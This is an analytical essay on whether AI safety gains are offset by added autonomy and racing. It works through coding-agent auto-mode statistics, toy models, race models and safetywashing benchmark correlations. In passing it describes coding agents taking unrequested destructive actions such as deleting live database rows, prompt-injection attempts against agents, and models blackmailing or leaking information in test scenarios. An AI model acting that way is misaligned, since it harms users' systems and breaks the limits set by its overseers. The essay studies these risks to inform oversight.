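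A rougher comparison is between competing developers. If those with weak safeguards release equally capable models just as quickly, release evidently doesn't depend on safeguards. Safeguards would then mostly be a burden that careful companies choose to accept, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its commitment to pause. But if customers or governments refused models without such protection, developers would need safeguards to do business, and better ones would lead to more use.

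OpenAI has since proposed rules that would apply to all the leading developers. The developers would agree on capability thresholds, and each would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would be of how well people can monitor a model. Developers would judge when a model had reached a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text.

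Shared rules would answer Anthropic's objection that a company which pauses alone falls behind, and OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively. But the proposal does not specify the threshold or what a company must do to pass the check, and it is unclear who would enforce it. Asked about AI in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

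## How to count the safety gain and the added autonomy together

OpenAI's new safeguards made its model training safer and also allowed more of it. In cases like this, whether total harm falls depends on how much safer each hour of activity becomes and how much activity increases.

### Total harm and break-even growth

The harm from an activity is

total harm = exposure × harmful events per unit × severity

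For driving, these are the miles driven, the crashes per mile and the damage done by an average crash. The last two terms multiplied together are the harm per unit. If a safety feature changes the harm per unit from h₀ to h₁ while exposure grows from E₀ to E₁, total harm is back at its old level when

E₁ × h₁ = E₀ × h₀

so exposure can grow by a factor of

break-even growth = E₁ / E₀ = h₀ / h₁

A feature that halves the harm per mile therefore reduces total harm unless people drive more than twice as far. By Waymo's figures for injury crashes, 3.77 per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for its own cars, miles driven would have to grow 5.6-fold to cancel the safety gain. By the insurers' figures, 4.06 and 1.28, they would have to grow 3.2-fold. Both calculations assume that the average crash is equally severe for human drivers and Waymo's cars. Driverless taxi trips add no miles to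 the total when they replace trips people would have made by car anyway, so even the 3.2-fold limit leaves plenty of room for growth.

AI developers seldom measure all the terms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and found that 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For example, if a model answers 5% of requests of a kind that makes up one in 1,000 real requests, it gives five such answers per 100,000 requests. Calculating total harm also requires knowing how many requests people make and how much damage an answer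 does.

### What the coding-agent figures imply

Anthropic's study of paid testers provides enough numbers to try the formula. The testers let through 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and auto mode let through 116 of the same commands. The break-even growth is

910 / 116 = 7.8

If dangerous commands come up equally often per unit of work, agents could do almost eight times as much work before the number getting through returned to its old level. Business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more proposed code changes. If that is a fair measure of work, the result is much better than before, but a tenfold increase would be too much:

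25% more work: 116 × 1.25 = 145, or 84% fewer than 910

ten times the work: 116 × 10 = 1,160, or 27% more than 910

The shares of flagged real sessions with serious unrequested harm, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, give a smaller margin:

6.3 / 2.4 = 2.6

The answers differ because they measure different things. In the tester study, both checks faced the same commands, so the ratio compares only how well the checks work. Harm in a real session also depends on how often the agent tries something dangerous and whether damage follows. If agents in auto mode tried dangerous things three times as often, perhaps because people gave them longer jobs, the first estimate would fall from 7.8 to 2.6. The same drop would occur if real users caught about 71% of dangerous commands, rather than the testers' 13.6%. The gap may instead come from the way Anthropic's systems flag sessions,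 in which case 2.6 could be too high or too low.

On either estimate, 25% more work would still leave less harm than before. But the 25% figure covers only business customers, and the growth in total use could be much larger. The ninefold increase that Vorwerck reports in the time between interruptions measures autonomy, not the volume of work, so comparing it with 7.8 doesn't show that harm has risen. An agent may be doing the same jobs as before with a ninth of the interruptions.

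### How the baseline changes the answer

These calculations compare auto mode with users who approve commands much as the testers did. The table adds users who run their agents without checks and users who review commands carefully. The 95% in the last row is an assumption.

| What the user would otherwise do | Dangerous commands let through, of 1,053 | Break-even growth with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
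| Run the agent with no checks | 1,053 | 9.1 |
| Approve out of habit, like the testers | 910 | 7.8 |
| Review carefully and catch 95% | 53 | 0.46 |

A break-even growth below 1 means the activity would have to shrink. The careful reviewer who switches to auto mode would have to cut the agent's work by more than half to be as safe as before.

About a quarter of sessions used to start with no checks. If everyone else behaved like the testers, the average user would let through about 946 commands, and the break-even growth would be 8.2. That average is a poor measure of what happens to a small group of careful users. If they are the people who work on live databases, where a mistake does the most damage, their losses could outweigh many small gains elsewhere.

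The baseline also has to include growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose use of coding agents triples in a year but would have doubled without auto mode. Auto mode is then responsible for growth by a factor of 3 / 2 = 1.5, which is the number to compare with the break-even growth. If 1.5 is below break-even, total harm may still rise over the year, but auto mode would not be the reason.

### Rare, severe and simultaneous failures

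A sum of average harms works well for frequent, moderate accidents such as minor car crashes. It works badly when the worst outcomes are rare. For example, all 720 of Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection attempts against the newest Claude models in auto mode failed. Dividing the old rate by zero would give an infinite break-even growth. But a system that fails once in 240 attempts still has about a 5% chance of getting through 720 without a failure:

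(1 − 1/240)^720 ≈ 0.05

A failure rate of 0.4% is therefore hard to rule out, and it is higher than the 0.09% that Trajectory Labs measured for the same models without auto mode. So the test can't show that auto mode reduced this risk. Its 720 attempts provide even less information than 720 independent ones would, because it repeated each scenario ten times.

Severity is also hard to add up because the grades rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. When Anthropic graded the harm in real sessions, a 0 was a reversible change to the user's own workspace, a 7 was something like deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 was company-wide and irreversible, such as leaking all of a company's source code. A 10 may be a thousand times as bad as a 7, but counting every session graded 7 or above treats them as equal. A system that prevented several 7s and caused one extra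 10 would then appear to be an improvement.

Failures can also happen to everyone at once. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing a database through an agent's mistake, and the mistakes are independent, about ten companies lose one each year, and rarely more than 20. If all 1,000 instead rely on the same automatic check, which has a 1% chance a year of a flaw that affects every customer, the average is still ten a year, but in a year when the flaw occurs, all 1,000 lose their databases together. Insurers and repair firms could cope with ten or 20 losses a year, but probably not with 1,000 at once. Human reviewers, even careless ones, tend to make their mistakes at different times.

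*AI Safety* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a safety measure is certain to make things worse. If a climber is sure to fall at some point, chalk on her hands harms her, because it helps her climb higher first and a higher fall does more damage. Similarly, suppose an AI system is certain to fail eventually and would do more damage if it were more powerful. A safety measure that delayed the failure until the system was more powerful would then make things worse.

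The conclusion follows from those conditions, but the condition that failure is certain is very strong. If the chalk reduces her chance of falling from 100% to 30% and a fall from the greater height is three times as bad, her expected harm goes from 1 to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, a slight improvement. The argument is a good reason to ask whether a safety measure prevents a failure or only delays it, and how much larger the system will grow in the meantime.

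### A toy model of how much autonomy a developer chooses

So far we have taken the growth in exposure as given. But developers choose how much autonomy to allow, and better safety changes how much is worth allowing. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

A developer lets an agent run unattended for a hours. The expected loss is

m × k × a² / 2

where m is the share of dangerous actions that the checks miss and k sets the scale of the damage. The loss grows with the square of the time because a longer run gives the agent more chances to make a mistake and gives each mistake longer to spread.

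Suppose first that every hour is worth the same amount, b. The developer lengthens the run until another hour would add as much loss as benefit, which happens when b = m × k × a. This gives

a = b / (mk)

loss = b² / (2mk)

Because m is now in the denominator, better checks increase the total loss. When the miss rate falls, the developer adds enough autonomy to more than cancel the safety gain.

Now suppose that each doubling of the run is worth the same, so that going from one hour to two adds as much benefit as going from four to eight. The benefit is then b × ln a, the best choice satisfies a² = b / (mk), and the loss is b / 2 whatever the miss rate. Wilde predicted the same full compensation for drivers, although nobody in this model has a target level of risk.

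If a rule caps a below what the developer would choose, the loss falls in proportion to m. The table shows what happens when the miss rate falls from 20% to 10%, with b at $20 and k at $100.

| Benefit of autonomy | Length of run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every hour | 1 hour → 2 hours | $10 → $20 |
| The same for every doubling | 1 hour → 1.4 hours | $10 → $10 |
| Either, with a one-hour cap | 1 hour → 1 hour | $10 → $5 |

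The doubled loss in the top row may be worth accepting because the benefit also doubles, from $20 to $40, so the developer comes out $20 ahead instead of $10. Someone who bears all the losses and still chooses more autonomy has presumably gained from the safety feature.

The result changes when other people bear most of the loss. If the developer pays only a quarter of it, the developer chooses a four-hour run at a 20% miss rate, with a benefit of $80 and a total loss of $160. At a 10% miss rate, the developer chooses an eight-hour run, with a benefit of $160 and a total loss of $320. The improvement therefore raises society's net loss from $80 to $160. In this model, better checks make society worse off whenever the developer bears less than half the loss.

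Real cases are probably milder than the top row. A developer eventually runs out of useful work for an agent, and after that, better checks reduce the loss just as they do under a cap. Contrary to Peltzman's claim, drivers usually offset only part of a safety gain by taking more risks. But a driver can be hurt in a crash, whereas an AI developer may bear only a small part of the damage.

### Models of technology races

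Competition gives developers another reason to use safety gains to move faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a 2022 model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. A breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, but each company then accepts more risk to get ahead of its rivals, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

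Modeling Cooperation adds that total risk can even rise, but considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it happens only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for who wins the race. In the model, if companies care so little about safety that they already push performance as far as they can, a breakthrough can't lead them to go further, so risk falls. Small improvements are most likely to disappear when companies are fairly cautious, because caution was holding them back.

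Two recent papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh suggest that the type of safety improvement also matters. In their *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms develop a technology that could cause a disaster and wipe out both firms' profits. Each can see at once if the other stops. A firm continues as long as the percentage that further development adds to its profits exceeds the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time.

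To apply this rule, suppose that each month of development adds 10% to profits, and that the monthly hazard starts at zero and climbs by one percentage point a month. The firms stop after ten months, when the hazard reaches 10%. The hazards add up to 10 × 0.10 / 2 = 0.5, and the probability of disaster is

1 − e^(−0.5) = 39%

If safety research halves the rate at which the hazard climbs, the firms stop after 20 months, the hazards add up to 1, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−1) = 63%. This result matches the top row of the toy model and, like that row, depends on the benefit never levelling off.

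In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and start again. There is no danger unless a firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by staying level with the threshold. A lower hazard favours racing because firms have less to fear from getting ahead of the threshold. Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less by waiting for the threshold to rise.

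The simplest version of the model, in which the hazard is constant once a firm is ahead of the threshold, shows how large the difference can be. Let a firm's own progress raise its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lower them at a rate of 1. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing when the hazard is below

(1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5

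and racing stops being a stable outcome when it is above

(1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1

Reducing the hazard from 1.2 to 0.4 would therefore move the firms from pacing, which is safe, to racing. But if safety research sped up to 0.9 of the maximum, the two limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.4 would again favour pacing. Containing accidents and helping safety research keep up could both count as safety work, yet have opposite effects on the race.

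Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more optimistic about extra safety effort but finds that speed matters more. Gan considers three AI labs racing through an 18-month period in which AI comes to surpass human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% comes from a scenario and isn't an estimate of the real risk. If every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the chance falls to 53.6%. If a common rule instead slows all the labs to the pace that is best for them jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

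Slowing down helps so much in Gan's analysis because Gan assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing with time, so researchers know more when each new model arrives. If they learned nothing in the extra months, the labs would only spend longer running dangerous systems, and slower development could add risk.

Helping the developer who is behind can also backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models the effect of an alignment tax, which it calls a "safety tax". When that tax is high, subsidies that bring competitors' abilities closer together encourage those competitors to cut corners on safety, because a small advantage is then more likely to decide who wins.

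None of these papers measures how real companies respond to a safety improvement, but they do show that we should look at whether fear of an accident is currently limiting a developer. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that it sometimes is. A safeguard that removes the reason for a pause is then likely to lead to more development, though we can't tell from the models whether the extra risk cancels a tenth of the safety gain or all of it.

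### "Safetywashing" and what safety tests measure

To weigh a safety gain against added capability, researchers need to tell the two apart. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, examined whether common safety benchmarks measure safety separately from capability.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They combined the results into one capability score, a weighted average that gives more weight to the tests that best separate the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed:

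correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. If five models are in the same order on both lists except that two neighbours have swapped places, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / 120 = 0.9, or 90%. A correlation of −100% would mean that the order is exactly reversed, with the most capable model the least safe. The table gives some of the results.

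| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that get round its refusals | −31% |
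| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model and present the result as progress in safety. The negative correlations are more worrying, since they suggest that some dangers grow as models improve.

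How a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. Two common measures of how well a model estimates its chance of being right had correlations of 20% and 95.5% with the model's accuracy on the same questions. The second correlation is higher because that measure also rewards correct answers.

One reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI and not the tests themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. A researcher could also lower the correlation by choosing more models with strong safety training. adamk, one of the researchers, agreed that the result depends on the choice of models and might not hold for later ones. He defended it as a practical first step towards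 finding which problems will remain as models grow. Another reader pointed out that if scores on a test hardly vary, a company can't use it to advertise much progress, however high the correlation.

A more important limitation for the debate about side effects is that a high correlation across models doesn't show that a particular safety method makes a model more capable. Among children of different ages, height and reading ability go together, but reading lessons don't make anyone taller. To find out whether a method increases capability, researchers have to train the same model with and without it and measure both safety and capability. The study's result for MT-Bench fits the critics' view that RLHF mostly made models more useful, but it can't settle that dispute.

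More recent work suggests that the correlations are less stable than they looked. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models from 2024 and 2025 in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. With the group expanded to 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no real change. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models (−0.64) also vanished among 18 (+0.02).

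Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. They measured only knowledge, not skill at using tools, so other capabilities may explain some of the difference. Still, the finding suggests that developers have considerable freedom to make a model of a given capability more or less safe.

### Which safety work to favour, and when to cap autonomy

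One response to these problems is to favour safety work that adds little capability. This applies differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2002, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to report effects on general capability alongside their safety results and, as an extra precaution, to avoid methods that raise it. *Safetywashing* adds that safety researchers should work on the problems that persist as models get larger, because companies will solve the others anyway.

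That is sensible advice for choosing between research projects, and following it sacrifices little when two projects are about equally promising. But it doesn't address autonomy directly. The classifier in auto mode doesn't make Claude more capable, and a camera that watches the driver doesn't improve a car's steering. Both would have passed a test for capability side effects, yet both led people to give a machine more freedom.

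Safety methods that make a product slower or less useful have a different disadvantage, since careful companies may be the only ones to adopt them. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) argues that such research then slows the careful companies and lets reckless ones take the lead. Its author recommends shifting money and effort to regulation that binds everyone. The argument depends on safeguards hampering products enough to change which companies lead, which the author admits is one of its weaker points.

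Another response is to accept side effects when the safety gain is larger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them, and measuring the trade-off in conditions as close as possible to real use. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a careful developer that gets ahead has less to gain from further speed, so more capability may lead it to spend more on safety. This effect is weakened because advances soon spread to competitors. Redwood Research also warns that this reasoning fails when a company adopts safeguards mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff, because it will then choose whichever measures please them.

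With this approach, it is hard to know whether the safety gain is larger. Nobody could have said in 2017 how much use RLHF would lead to. Safety methods can also have side effects besides added capability. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some methods for making models follow their developers' intentions also make them more useful to people who want to do harm, as happened when InstructGPT became better at producing toxic text on request. It proposes that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of this risk. A company releasing a safety feature could do something similar by publishing the break-even growth beforehand and the actual growth a year later. This would take little effort and would reveal a bad guess before the harm had grown very large.

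The remaining option is to cap autonomy when safety improves, so that the whole gain goes to reducing harm. Of these approaches, only this one lowers the loss in every version of the toy model. In Gan's model, a common limit on speed achieves far more than extra safety research, so Gan is sceptical of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model they race as before.

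A cap prevents the useful work that more autonomy would have allowed, and people may evade it, as the users who turned off their permission prompts did. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all labs, because its rivals slow down only partway.

A cap doesn't have to stop all growth, though. If the break-even growth for coding agents is somewhere between 2.6 and 7.8, a company that let its agents do twice as much work would still have at least 23% less harm than before:

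2 / 2.6 = 0.77

A company could raise the limit later if its own records supported the higher estimate. For rare and severe failures, it makes more sense to restrict what an agent may do than to limit how much it does. For example, a company can let agents write and test code all night but require a person to approve any deletion from a live database. Most of the extra work can still go ahead under this rule.
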